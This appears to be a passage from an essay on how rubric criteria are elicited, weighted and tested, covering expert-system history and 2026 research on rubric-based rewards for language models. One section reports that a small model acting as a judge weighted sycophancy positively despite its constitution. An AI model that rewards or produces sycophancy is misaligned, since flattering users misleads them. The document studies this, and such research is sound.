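AQUINAS, the successor to ETS, let users state constraints as well as preferences. Constraints remove the unsuitable cities, and preferences rank the rest. Rubrics need something similar, because an answer that gives a dangerous dose shouldn't earn the lost points back by being well organised. OpenRubrics partly does this by marking a prompt's explicit requirements as hard rules.

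### One construct, several meanings

Yorke questioned the other assumption after rating four acquaintances on "generous – mean" and noting what came to mind for each. One had let Yorke take the credit for joint work, another had given Yorke an open invitation to stay, and a third had offered to lend Yorke a nearly new Volvo. The fourth tended to put their own name prominently on work that was largely Yorke's. Yorke considered the first two equally generous, but for quite different reasons, which the ratings don't show.

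Yorke concluded that a label like "generous" covers several narrower constructs, and that different people bring different ones to mind. Splitting the label would make the ratings more exact, but it would leave most cells in the grid empty, because a construct as narrow as offering someone a car applies to few acquaintances.

Yorke admitted that there was little evidence for this effect, but it seems plausible for written work. An editor might call a drug-trial report "detailed" because it accounts for every patient who dropped out, and a travel article "detailed" because it describes the smell of a market. A single weight for "detailed" would then cover two qualities that the editor may not value equally. A rubric written for one prompt is less prone to this problem than a bank of criteria shared between many prompts.

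### Stated weights, fitted weights and equal weights

Experts can state their weights, or a researcher can infer them from the experts' decisions. To infer them, the researcher scores each case on every criterion and finds the weights that bring the weighted sum of the scores closest to the expert's verdicts. Henry Wallace, later US vice-president, proposed analysing corn judging this way in 1923.

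Stated and fitted weights often differ. In a 1971 review of the research, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein found that people overestimate the weight they give to minor factors and underestimate how much they rely on a few major ones. In Nisbett and Bellows's experiment, the people who read the job applicant's file also misjudged what had influenced them on three of the four judgements. So an editor who divides 100 points fairly evenly among ten criteria may still rely mostly on two when making decisions.

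Fitted weights are the obvious choice for reproducing an expert's verdicts. Dawes (1979) showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that the choice of weights matters less than one might expect for making correct predictions. He compared several ways of predicting outcomes that researchers could check. The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome, where 1 is perfect.

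| What was predicted | Human judges | Weights fitted to the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

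A formula fitted to the judges' own decisions beat the judges every time, probably because it applied their standards more consistently than they did. But random weights did about as well or better, as long as each criterion counted in the right direction, so the judges' weights evidently contained little expertise. Equal weights did better still, and in three of the four rows they beat weights that researchers had fitted to actual outcomes and then tested on new cases.

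Dawes's explanation is that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In a study by Einhorn, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded specific features of each and rated the overall severity. The severity ratings were almost unrelated to how long the patients lived, but the recorded features did predict survival when a statistical formula combined them.

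Weights also matter less than they seem to when criteria don't conflict. If *X* and *Y* are uncorrelated and equally variable, the scores *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* still correlate at 0.80. The correlation between the scores rises to 0.93 if *X* and *Y* correlate at 0.5, and falls to 0.50 if they correlate at −0.5. Weights therefore matter most when an answer that does well on one criterion tends to do badly on the other.

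Equal weights work only if the scores are on comparable scales. Dawes gives the example of two graduate applicants, one with a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, and the other with 680 and 3.7. Adding the raw numbers would make the grades irrelevant. Viable applicants ranged from about 500 to 800 on the test and from 3.0 to 4.0 in grades. The first applicant leads by 23% of the range on the test, and the second leads by 40% of the range in grades, so the second should rank higher.

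Fitting weights to outcomes also takes a lot of data. Dawes says a researcher needs 15 or 20 cases for each criterion before fitted weights do better than equal weights on new cases. A ten-criterion rubric would need 150 to 200 cases.

### When the whole differs from the sum

All of Dawes's comparisons had an outcome to check against, but nobody can look up how good an essay really was. Dawes thought equal weights could be useful even without a measurable outcome, which is reasonable but goes beyond the evidence in the table.

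Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, argued that a teacher's judgement of a whole essay can be better than the sum of its scores on preset criteria. Experienced markers sometimes find an essay brilliant even though it isn't outstanding on every criterion, which it would have to be to get top marks from the sum. An essay can also do well on every criterion and still be mediocre overall.

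Published essay rubrics commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, while one collection compiled from such lists had more than 50. Sometimes the marker knows that the total score differs from the grade they think is right because a crucial quality isn't on the list. But the teacher has told students that only the listed criteria will count, so using another would break that promise. Markers often adjust the scores on the listed criteria until the total matches the grade they think is right.

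Other research suggests that markers often start with the overall grade. Bloxham, Boyd and Orr (2011), in *Mark my words*, asked twelve lecturers to think aloud while grading two assignments. The lecturers judged the work as a whole, and many didn't use the written criteria. Those who did mostly used them afterwards to refine, check or justify the grade. If markers choose criterion scores to match the grade, a formula with weights fitted to those scores can predict the grade very well without showing how the markers reached it.

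Dawes's results are a good reason not to trust markers just because they feel confident. The admissions committee at Oregon also chose its students carefully, but its ratings correlated at only 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings of those students. Sadler's evidence comes from conversations with academics and doesn't show how often a marker's overall judgment differs from the sum of the scores on each criterion, or which is right when they differ.

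But the two arguments conflict less than they appear to. Dawes compared people with formulas that used the same information, whereas in Sadler's best examples the marker notices something the formula leaves out. An expert may be better at noticing a missing criterion even if a formula is better at combining the listed ones.

Sadler proposes testing a list of criteria by trying to find or write an outstanding piece of work that doesn't excel on every criterion, and a poor one that does well on all of them. If people can't produce either, the list is probably sufficient.

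### Counting one quality several times

Sadler also describes markers who find that criteria overlap as they work down a list. By the time they reach a later criterion, the earlier ones may have already covered everything it was meant to measure. Adding the scores then counts the same quality more than once.

Suppose an editor scores reports from 1 to 5 on detail, thoroughness, sourcing and accuracy, and weights the four scores equally. All the scores except accuracy rise with length.

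| | Detailed | Thorough | Well sourced | Accurate | Equal weights | Half the weight on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short report | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2.75 | 3.50 |
| Long report | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4.00 | 3.00 |

If the first three scores depend entirely on length, length determines three quarters of the total, although the editor never listed it as a criterion. It affects the ranking even more. If length and accuracy are unrelated and their scores vary equally, length accounts for 90% of the variance in the totals, because the weights are 3 to 1 and their contributions to the variance are proportional to the squares, 9 to 1. Training a policy model on this score would favour long reports. Giving accuracy half the weight and the other three criteria a sixth each reverses the ranking.

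The editor could see from the matching scores in a grid that the three criteria rise and fall together, but not why. They may all measure length, or thoroughness and good sourcing may be separate virtues that usually occur together, in which case each deserves some weight. A short report with excellent sources would help the editor tell which explanation is right.

Dawes's best-known example of equal weights has an overlap of this kind. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their bullets with hollow-point ones, which opponents said would cause far worse injuries. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, then had ballistics experts rate the available bullets on three criteria: how well a bullet stopped someone from returning fire, how likely it was to cause serious injury and how likely it was to harm bystanders. The policymakers couldn't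 agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal ones. The city adopted the bullet with the highest total, which was better at stopping people than the existing one and less likely to injure them.

The ratings for serious injury and harm to bystanders were almost identical. Equal weights therefore gave about two thirds of the score to avoiding harm and one third to stopping power. Nobody had chosen that balance, though it may well be the right one. The effect was probably limited here, because only eight bullets were worth considering. For each of the others, some other bullet was at least as good on both stopping power and harm, and better on at least one.

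### Weights in automated scoring

Developers who have a rubric can set its weights by hand, fit them to preferences, or let a judge model read the criteria and give one overall score. An overall score can take account of hard limits and unlisted qualities, but it hides how much each criterion counted. Rubrics as Rewards compared hand-set weights with overall scores when training a model on medical questions, and overall scores worked somewhat better. Support Vector Rubrics did much better with fitted weights than a judge using rubrics it had written itself, but the criteria also differed, so the gain can't be attributed to the weights alone.

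Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, studied what can be learned from fitted weights and what happens when developers change them. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Anthropic's constitution, a long public statement of how its Claude models should behave, into 329 criteria. Their experiments used 89 of these, mainly those on which answers varied enough to be informative.

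Each criterion had to measure a single behaviour, with a higher score always meaning more of it. For example, excessive harshness and excessive softness in feedback became separate criteria. A repertory grid would probably put them at opposite poles of one construct. The best feedback would then be in the middle, but a weighted sum can only reward movement towards one end.

Three fairly small models (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B) each scored a set of answers on the 89 criteria. Each also read the constitution and ranked the same answers by how well they followed it. Gaebler and colleagues found the weights that best predicted each model's ranking. They used a version of the formula for preference pairs in which the chance that an answer comes next in the ranking is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its score. The weights therefore describe each model's preferences rather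 than a human expert's.

Gemma's weight for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) was positive, although the constitution discourages sycophancy. Qwen's was near zero and GPT-OSS's was negative. A model's judgments, like people's, can evidently follow different standards from the ones it was given. But a fitted weight measures only what a criterion adds once the others are taken into account, so if several criteria overlap, one can get a misleading weight or even the wrong sign.

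To test the effect of changing the weights, Gaebler and colleagues chose the highest-scoring answer to each prompt from a fixed set and trained the model on those answers. Penalising sycophancy made all three models' ratings of a text depend less on whether the user claimed to like it. The training used poems and mathematical solutions, but the improvement also appeared when the models rated arguments. On prompts for which the more helpful of two answers was also the less safe one, giving helpfulness more weight made answers both more helpful and more harmful.

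The researchers also tried an infinite weight, which works as a strict priority. With an infinite penalty on sycophancy, the program first finds the least sycophantic answers and uses the other criteria only to choose among them. This is stricter than a constraint. A five-hour limit on flights would leave both Paris and Tenerife on the traveller's list. With a strict priority on nearness, the traveller would always choose the nearer one, however cold it was.

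The researchers got similar results in another version, which didn't allow a negative weight for desirable behaviour or a positive one for undesirable behaviour. That version is close to Dawes's division of labour, in which people decide what to look for and which direction is better, and a formula combines the criteria.

Restricting a reward to listed criteria can also keep out bias. Gaebler and colleagues altered preference labels for job recommendations to increasingly favour gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models trained on these labels passed the bias on to the policy model, but the rubric-based rewards passed on very little. The rubric could record that an answer treated men and women differently, but not which group benefited, so no weight could directly reward the stereotype. If the rubric also had no criterion for a good reason behind a preference, the fitted weights could not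 account for that reason either.

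## When experts hold different standards

The Denver policymakers couldn't agree on how to weight their criteria, but they were all weighting the same ones. When experts state their own criteria, two experts may use the same word for different things or different words for the same thing. Anyone who pools their answers needs to know which has happened.

### Four ways to compare two experts

In *Comparing Conceptual Structures*, Shaw and Gaines compare two experts' constructs by asking whether the experts use the same term and whether they draw the same distinction between the elements. The possible answers give four cases. Most of the examples below come from their study of geographers who specialised in mapping techniques, such as ways of estimating a surface from scattered measurements.

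| Case | Term | Distinction | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Same | Same | Both experts divide techniques into "global" and "local" in much the same way |
| Conflict | Same | Different | Both use "requires a model", but for different techniques |
| Correspondence | Different | Same | One says "mathematically complex" where the other says "heavy computing load" |
| Contrast | Different | Different | One mathematician proves a theorem with algebra and another proves it with geometry |

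Conflict is the most troublesome case for anyone writing a rubric, because the experts seem to agree when they use the same words to mean different things. Research on AI alignment may have a similar conflict over the word "values". *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) found that 79% of the papers it reviewed neither defined nor described the term, and that many used it interchangeably with "preferences" and "intentions".

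The four cases also leave out differences in what people want. Two editors may agree exactly on which reports take a side, while one prefers those reports and the other rejects them. This would count as consensus under Shaw and Gaines's scheme, because it compares only how people describe things.

### Exchanging grids

To find out which case holds, the experts first agree on a set of elements. Working alone, each then produces a grid of constructs and ratings. If a construct in one grid closely matches a construct with a different name in the other, the two correspond. If it has no close match, it is in contrast. The experts then swap grids with the ratings removed, and each rates the elements on the other's constructs. They are in consensus on a construct if their ratings are similar, and in conflict if the ratings differ.

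Shaw and Gaines counted a match above 80% as agreement and one below 70% as disagreement. When expert B rated 11 techniques on expert A's 12 constructs, four constructs passed 80%, with "interval data – nominal data" the highest at 91%. Three were between 70% and 80%, and the other five were below even the 60% average for random ratings. So for almost half of A's constructs, knowing the label gave B little idea of how A would apply it, although the two worked closely together.

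You can't tell from a low match why two experts' ratings differ. Expert A thought that a technique called probability mapping required a model, and expert B thought it didn't. When somebody asked, the explanation was that they meant different things by "model", but the ratings alone would also have fit a disagreement about the technique. Their ratings of probability mapping matched at only 44% over all 12 constructs, so the word "model" can't have been their only difference.

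The evidence for correspondence is weaker. Another comparison matched each of A's 16 constructs with the closest of B's 18, and 10 of the 16 matches were above 80%. But close matches can easily arise by chance with 18 candidates, each of which the program could also reverse. If A and B had rated the 12 techniques at random on the nine-point scale, around three in ten constructs would still have had a match above 80%, and almost all would have had one above 70%. Such chance matches probably explain why Shaw and Gaines found no clear contrast between A and B, which they attributed to the pair's close working relationship.

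Experts can also converge during the exercise. "Honours data points" was one of the five conflicts in the exchange, with a 50% match, but A's and B's versions matched at 86.5% in the other comparison. Shaw and Gaines think this is probably because the experts had discussed the exchanged grids before making the later ones.

The main drawback is the work involved. Each expert fills in one grid of their own and one for every colleague, so three experts produce nine grids and ten produce a hundred.

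### Showing the dissent

Builders of expert systems often wanted one set of rules from several experts. *Validation of computational models based on multiple Heterogeneous knowledge sources* describes a system by Dungan and Chandler that combined rule weights from four sources into a single estimate for each rule.

Averaging experts' ratings can hide a problem that only one of them knows about, and catching such problems is why a builder wants more than one expert. Suppose three travel advisers rate Bangkok from 1 (suitable) to 5 (unsuitable) for people with asthma. Two give it a 1, and the third, who knows about the smog in January, gives it a 5. The average is 2.3, so the program still recommends Bangkok with a mild reservation, although none of the advisers holds that view.

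Boose's ETS kept each expert's rules separate and showed the strongest dissent beside the consensus. A traveller with asthma, for example, would see Bangkok near the top of one list and at the bottom of another, and could ask why. AQUINAS also let users ask for dissenting opinions. The dissenter may be wrong, and a program that shows only the strongest dissent hides the others. But the person affected by the decision at least learns that there is a disagreement to check. A policy model in training receives a single number, which doesn't show whether the experts disagreed.

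### CoVal

OpenAI's CoVal, short for "crowd-originated, values-aware rubrics", collects criteria for questions on which people want different things. The prompts include questions about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy and about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) explain that about 1,000 people from 19 countries each saw up to 20 such prompts.

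For each prompt, participants ranked four answers, then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also add and rate their own criteria, which nobody else rated. After language models helped remove unusable entries, about 15,000 criteria remained for 986 prompts.

OpenAI published the criteria in two forms. One of them, CoVal-full, keeps all the usable criteria, including contradictory ones. For each criterion an answer meets, it earns points equal to the criterion's average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated that criterion. This gives a lone participant a good deal of influence, since one person's rating of 10 counts as much as an average rating of 5 from 16 people.

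CoVal-core is much shorter. A language model, with some human review, merges criteria that repeat each other and keeps up to four that are highly rated and compatible. For the polygyny prompt, one person wanted relevant Islamic context and another wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The core version omits both requests. It includes a criterion about the effect on gender equality, although the second person also wanted the answer limited to economic advantages.

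To test the scores, Hitzig and colleagues had 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. A given person preferred the answer with the higher CoVal score a little over 60% of the time. The scores ordered pairs of answers the same way as the crowd's average ranking 75% of the time for the full version and 76% for the core.

If people typically split 65 to 35 over a pair of answers, no single score could match their individual choices more than 65% of the time, so 60% is close to the best possible. The 75% may be inflated, though, because each person compared the crowd's earlier favourite with two rewrites of it, one of which a model had produced by working in criteria from CoVal-full. On the four original answers, the figures were only 61% and 58%, even though participants had seen those answers before they wrote their criteria. Hitzig and colleagues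 warn that the two sets of answers are hard to compare.

The full and core versions ordered about 90% of pairs the same way, so removing most of the criteria barely changed the predictions. This result favors a short rubric, but a test against the crowd's average ranking is unlikely to detect the loss of a criterion that matters only to a minority.

Hitzig and colleagues also acknowledge that their participants chose to take part and don't represent people in general, that the ready-made criteria may have influenced what people wrote, and that the language models' quirks may have affected the merging. They don't regard the score as a measure of quality, and they say that any single score for a divided group is a compromise. They suggest also reporting results for different subgroups or weightings.

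Unlike exchanged grids, CoVal also doesn't test whether people mean the same thing by a criterion. Participants rated how much they cared about each criterion, but never applied one another's criteria to the answers. Two people who both gave "neutral tone" a 9 count as agreeing, even if they would call different answers neutral. CoVal merges criteria based on what their words appear to mean, so it would probably have kept the geographers' "mathematically complex" and "heavy computing load" separate and treated their two uses of "requires a model" as the same criterion.

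### What pooled labels can detect

Preference labels contain no terms, so they can't distinguish consensus from correspondence, or conflict from contrast. Even unanimous labels don't show that people drew the same distinction, as with Janet and Mary's school subjects. A pooled set of anonymous labels therefore can't identify any of the four cases.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that labels that force a choice between two answers can't show what kind of disagreement they contain. Suppose the labels for answers A and B split evenly. Half the people may always prefer A and the other half always B, everyone may be wavering between the two, or nobody may have a preference and the form made them pick one. The labels look identical in all three situations, however many a developer collects.

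Asking the same people twice separates lasting disagreement from the rest:

lasting disagreement = 2 × (*D*₂ − *D*₁)

Here *D*₂ is how often two different people give different labels for the pair, and *D*₁ is how often one person gives different labels on two occasions. If half the group always prefers A and half always prefers B, *D*₂ is 50% and *D*₁ is 0, so lasting disagreement is at its maximum of 1. If everyone wavers evenly between A and B, both are 50% and lasting disagreement is 0. It is also 0 if people have no preference and pick at random, so the form needs a "no preference" option. The proof assumes that a person's two labels are independent once their standard is fixed, which fails if people remember their first answer.

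Recording who gave each label also helps. If two people label many of the same pairs, a developer can see whether their choices differ in a regular way, but not how either person would describe the difference. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) points out that such patterns disappear once a dataset drops the annotators' identities. It also shows that missing labels can look like disagreement. One annotator had given an emotion for only 184 of 1,677 passages, and agreement with the others rose about fivefold when the comparison covered only those 184.

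Pooling can also hide how strongly people prefer an answer. Suppose a brief answer is worth 1 point more than a detailed one to 80% of patients, but the other 20% have a condition that makes the detailed answer worth 6 points more. The detailed answer is then better by 0.4 points on average. Under the usual formula for preference pairs, the larger group picks the brief answer 73% of the time and the smaller group almost never does, so the brief answer wins 59% of comparisons. A reward model fitted to the pooled labels would score the brief answer 0.34 points higher. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that this problem is general, because nobody can recover the average reward from anonymous preferences.

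Generating rubrics from such labels doesn't recover the minority's standard. Suppose seven of ten physicians prefer answer A, and the developer records A as the winner. The consistency filter that Liu and colleagues use will then reject a rubric that correctly states the other three physicians' standard.

### A rubric for each person

One response is to write a separate rubric for each person instead of pooling their standards. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes PARL, which bases a user's rubric on texts that the user has written. A model proposes criteria from a sample of these texts and drops any that the texts don't consistently meet. At the strictest setting, it keeps a criterion only if every text in the sample meets it. In training, the model earns more reward when its rubric scores the user's own text above imitations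 by other AI systems.

These comparisons find what makes someone's writing recognisable, which may differ from what they think is good. For example, an editor who writes long sentences may cut them from other people's reports. The strict setting also removes any criterion that applies only to some tasks, such as a rule the editor follows only in obituaries. *PREFINE* (2025), a method for personalised stories, has a language model play the user and write three to five criteria, so the rubric depends on how well the model imitates that person.

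A rubric can also belong to a group, as in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), which drew its criteria from members of the communities concerned. When a co-author who hadn't dealt with the participants applied the rubrics, agreement with another annotator varied widely and was particularly low for guide canes. Some criteria left out the visual details that community members used to judge the images. This is conflict in Shaw and Gaines's sense, between a community and an outsider reading its words.

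The main objection to personal rubrics is that they abandon a common standard. Even if a patient dislikes warnings, their rubric should still penalize an answer that leaves out a dangerous drug interaction. Zhang and colleagues regard the instruction-based criteria in *RubricBench* as an "objective foundation" for preference. For example, a request for a walking tour for elderly people implies rest breaks and accessible routes, whoever judges the answer.

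*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) provides some support for a common standard. It analysed 60,896 decisions by 186 physicians about whether an answer met a criterion. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, but differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in the decisions. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high for prompts that lacked context or were ambiguous as for prompts with no uncertainty. Real medical uncertainty made no difference to the odds. Adding the patient's age or medication to a prompt may therefore help more than writing a rubric for each physician.

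The 2.4%, however, measures only whether some physicians are more lenient overall than others. Two physicians who pass the same number of answers, but different ones, add nothing to it. Their differences are part of the 81.8% of variation that neither the physician nor the criterion explains, along with inconsistency and everything else particular to a case. Separating these would take repeated judgements by the same physicians.

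Mental health experts seem to have much less of a common standard. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot responses on eight factors, with shared instructions and a calibrated rubric. Reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect and 0.40 is a common minimum. It was lowest for responses about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, one psychiatrist put safety first, another put keeping the person engaged first, and the third gave weight to culture.

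In interviews like these, experts can be mistaken about their own reasons, and three people are too few to show how common each approach is. But their ratings differed in consistent directions, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale, so carelessness is a poor explanation. If Jafari and colleagues are right about the cause, averaging the three experts' ratings would train a model towards a standard none of them holds. Three separate rubrics would avoid that, but someone would still have to decide which one applies when a suicidal person writes to the chatbot.

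## Testing criteria against the expert's judgements

Once a developer has chosen a psychiatrist's standard, someone has to check that applying the rubric leads to that psychiatrist's verdicts. Builders of expert systems did this kind of check by having the expert and the program judge the same cases. A disagreement pointed to a criterion that was missing or wrong.

### Starting from the worst mistake

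Boose's ETS compared its ranking of the possible answers with the expert's. For example, the London travel adviser might test ETS on a pregnant traveller who wants somewhere warm and cheap.

| City | Program's rank | Adviser's rank | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangkok | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Tenerife | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Sydney | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Paris | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Oslo | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The correlation between these rankings is 0, which is what guessing would give on average. But without Bangkok the two lists are identical, so Bangkok is the program's only mistake. ETS looked for the most badly misplaced item and built new triads that included it. Comparing Bangkok, Tenerife and Sydney, the adviser might say that Bangkok has dengue fever, which is dangerous in pregnancy, and the other two don't. The adviser then rates every city on this new trait.

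Examining misplaced items is a better way to find a missing criterion than drawing triads at random, because something about a misplaced item has already changed a verdict. The method still depends on the test cases. An adviser who never tests the criteria on a pregnant traveller might never mention dengue.

WebGrid's method of adding each corrected case to the grid is quick, because the expert needn't explain the right answer. Shaw and Gaines describe repeating it until the system is "generally correct". But if two reports have identical ratings and the editor would publish only one, adding examples won't help, because the grid needs a new construct and somebody has to ask the editor for it.

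Once a case has been used to correct the system, it also stops being a fair test, because the system now has the answer. Builders therefore needed fresh cases with known right answers, but they rarely had them, and PUFF's 150 were unusual. Usually the only source of right answers was the expert, who was busy and not always consistent. An expert who sees the program's answer first may also accept one they would not have given themselves. In 2011, Compton, Peters and colleagues still called evaluation a major challenge in *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition*, and noted that there was little data on how experts used such tools.

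### Ripple-down rules

Compton had helped to maintain GARVAN-ES1, a Sydney expert system of the 1980s that commented on patients' test results. From that experience, Compton and Jansen argued in 1990 that experts never report how they reach a decision. Instead, experts justify why it is correct, and the justification varies with the context. It is adequate in that context but causes problems when an engineer treats it as a general rule. "Never" seems too strong, given Ericsson and Simon's evidence that people can report what they attended to, but the remedy works even if experts can sometimes report how they decided.

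The remedy was ripple-down rules, a method that stores each justification with the case that prompted it. Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, gives the example of a system that classifies animals. One of its rules is that anything that croaks is a frog. The system keeps the frog for which the expert wrote that rule as the rule's "cornerstone case". It is then given a new animal to classify.

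| | Stored frog | New animal |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Croaks | Croaks |
| Reproduces | In water | In water |
| Back legs | Not recorded | Short |
| Markings | Not recorded | Black spots |

The correction goes like this:

1. The system applies its rule and answers "frog".
2. The expert rejects this and enters "toad".
3. The system brings up the stored frog for comparison.
4. The expert picks a difference that justifies the new answer, such as the short back legs.
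5. The system adds an exception beneath the old rule: if an animal croaks and has short back legs, it is a toad.

The old rule doesn't change. The stored frog is still classified as a frog, because its record doesn't mention short legs. Only animals that croak can reach the exception, so the expert doesn't have to think about how the new rule might affect leopards. Some of MYCIN's experts had to look through similar rules before writing a new one, but here the expert needs to look at only one earlier case.

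The expert's task is like answering the grid question "How does the third one differ?", except that the difference has to justify a different verdict. The expert need not have had that difference in mind when they recognised the toad.

That makes the question easy to answer, but it's also easy to give an answer that fails on later cases. Black spots would have separated these two animals just as well, and the system would then have classified the next spotted frog as a toad. A comparison with only one stored frog can't reveal this problem. The expert would have to notice the mistake later and add an exception to the exception. Richards reports that corrections usually go only two or three rules deep, so experts seem to find a precise enough rule fairly soon.

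### Results from pathology laboratories

The first ripple-down system in routine use was PEIRS, which added comments to blood-test reports and similar results at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, an appendix to a book on the method, says that PEIRS ran for about four years from 1991. It started with about 200 rules and ended with about 2,000, which a trainee pathologist had built. PEIRS commented on about 100 of the laboratory's roughly 500 reports a day, and a pathologist checked the comments. It went out of use because the hospital's new information system couldn't exchange cases with it.

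Its successor is a commercial product from Pacific Knowledge Systems. According to *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, pathologists learn to use it in a few days and have built more than 800 knowledge bases, the largest with about 16,000 rules. They spent about 28 hours adding rules to a 3,000-rule knowledge base in its first year and 10 hours or less in each of the next seven. That is at most 98 hours, or about two minutes per rule, which is consistent with the company's figure of a minute or two. Rules are quick to add because the pathologist has already noticed what is wrong with the comment and only has to select the relevant feature on the screen.

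These results are much better evidence than a count of prototypes, because laboratories kept paying for the system and pathologists kept using it. But most of the figures come from the company, in which Compton has a small shareholding, and none is an error rate. Customers now issue over 80% of their patient-specific reports without a person checking them. If one of those reports has a bad comment, nobody corrects it or updates the system to prevent the same mistake.

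In a more direct test, IBM researchers compared ripple-down rules with a commercial tool and two machine-learning methods for cleaning up Indian street addresses. All four did about equally well on addresses from the same area as the training data. The ripple-down rules did much better than the others on addresses from across India, presumably because the people who wrote them had an idea of what an address should look like.

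The method has its own drawbacks. Early systems listed every difference between the new case and the stored one, but Richards says many later systems dropped the list because it was too long to review. In versions that allow several conclusions, more than one rule can produce the same wrong conclusion. If one rule classifies croaking animals as frogs and another classifies animals that eat flies as frogs, a toad that does both needs an exception to each rule. Commercial versions add the extra exceptions automatically.

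Detecting when a case is outside a program's competence is also hard. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* describes an attempt to make a system detect such cases and ask for help. Richards describes a check that recorded the values that had occurred with each conclusion and warned the pathologist about any new ones. It needed extra rules to prevent irrelevant warnings, such as those about ovulation for male patients.

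The method would be harder to apply to essays because, unlike laboratory reports, they aren't lists of measurements. An editor could still compare a wrongly scored essay with a correctly scored one and identify the important difference between them.

### What the consistency filter proves

The consistency filter also tests criteria against known judgements, but usually on only one pair. A judge using a rubric unrelated to the expert's standard will still pick the labelled winner half the time. The table shows how many of 1,000 such rubrics remain when each must pick the labelled winner on every pair.

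| Independent pairs | Unrelated rubrics that survive | Survivors if the writer saw the first label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 250 | 500 |
| 5 | 31 | 63 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |

The last column shows the results if a model that knows the winner can always find something in its favour. The model can write a rubric that rewards concision when the winner is shorter, or detail when it is longer. That rubric passes the pair it came from even though it is unrelated to why the expert preferred that answer. On new pairs, it does no better than any other unrelated rubric.

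*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests a rubric on one pair per prompt when the data has only a preferred and a rejected answer. When the data has a longer ranked list, the rubric must get at least half of the list's pairs right. The list test can be easier to pass by chance. Four answers make six pairs, and 15 of the 24 possible orders get at least three of them right, so a random ranking passes 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a single pair. The method then drops the pairs that the rubric got wrong and keeps the others as training data, so the data doesn't show where the rubric failed.

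The filter removes some bad rubrics. Suppose 200 of 1,000 candidates capture the expert's standard and lead the judge to the right answer 80% of the time, while the other 800 are unrelated to it and lead to the right answer half the time. After a test on one pair, 160 good rubrics and 400 unrelated ones remain, so the share of good ones rises from 20% to only 29%. Requiring five correct answers out of five would raise the share to 72%, but would also remove two thirds of the good rubrics. With 20 pairs and a pass mark of 14, about 183 good rubrics and 46 unrelated ones would remain, and 80% of those would be good.

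But a rubric for one prompt would then need 20 independent pairs of answers to that prompt, each labelled by an expert. One set of labels can test all the criteria that apply to many prompts, such as the principles of Findeis and colleagues, which is a strong argument for using criteria of that kind.

Even 20 pairs may not separate qualities that usually occur together, such as care and length.

### When a rubric changes the verdict

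The judge may also ignore the rubric. If it would pick the labelled winner 70% of the time anyway, about 700 of the 1,000 unrelated rubrics will pass. *C2*, from April 2026, deals with this by comparing the judge's confidence with and without the rubric. It uses the margin

*m* = ln(probability of the labelled winner / probability of the other answer)

A rubric is helpful if *m* is positive and higher than without the rubric, and misleading if *m* is negative and lower than without the rubric. Suppose a judge without a rubric gives the labelled winner a 60% chance of being better.

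| Rubric | Chance for the winner | *m* | Label in *C2* | Consistency filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.41 | | |
| Rubric 1 | 75% | 1.10 | Helpful | Keeps it |
| Rubric 2 | 55% | 0.20 | Neither | Keeps it |
| Rubric 3 | 30% | −0.85 | Misleading | Discards it |

Rubric 2 made the judge less sure of the right answer, but the consistency filter would keep it.

The researchers had a model write 16 rubrics for each of 5,000 preference pairs, without telling it which answer had won. When Tulu3-8B, a small model, wrote the rubrics, 4,903 of the pairs (98%) got at least one that led the judge to the right answer and at least one that led it to the wrong one. This is a strong reason to distrust a rubric that has passed a test on only one pair.

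Most rubrics that the models wrote for themselves barely changed the judge's confidence. To find out whether better rubrics would change it more, the researchers had GPT-5 rate rubrics for 300 difficult pairs and compared the judges' accuracy.

| Rubric given to the judge | Tulu3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Chosen at random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Rated good | 58.5% | 74.7% |
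| Rated bad | 39.6% | 49.3% |

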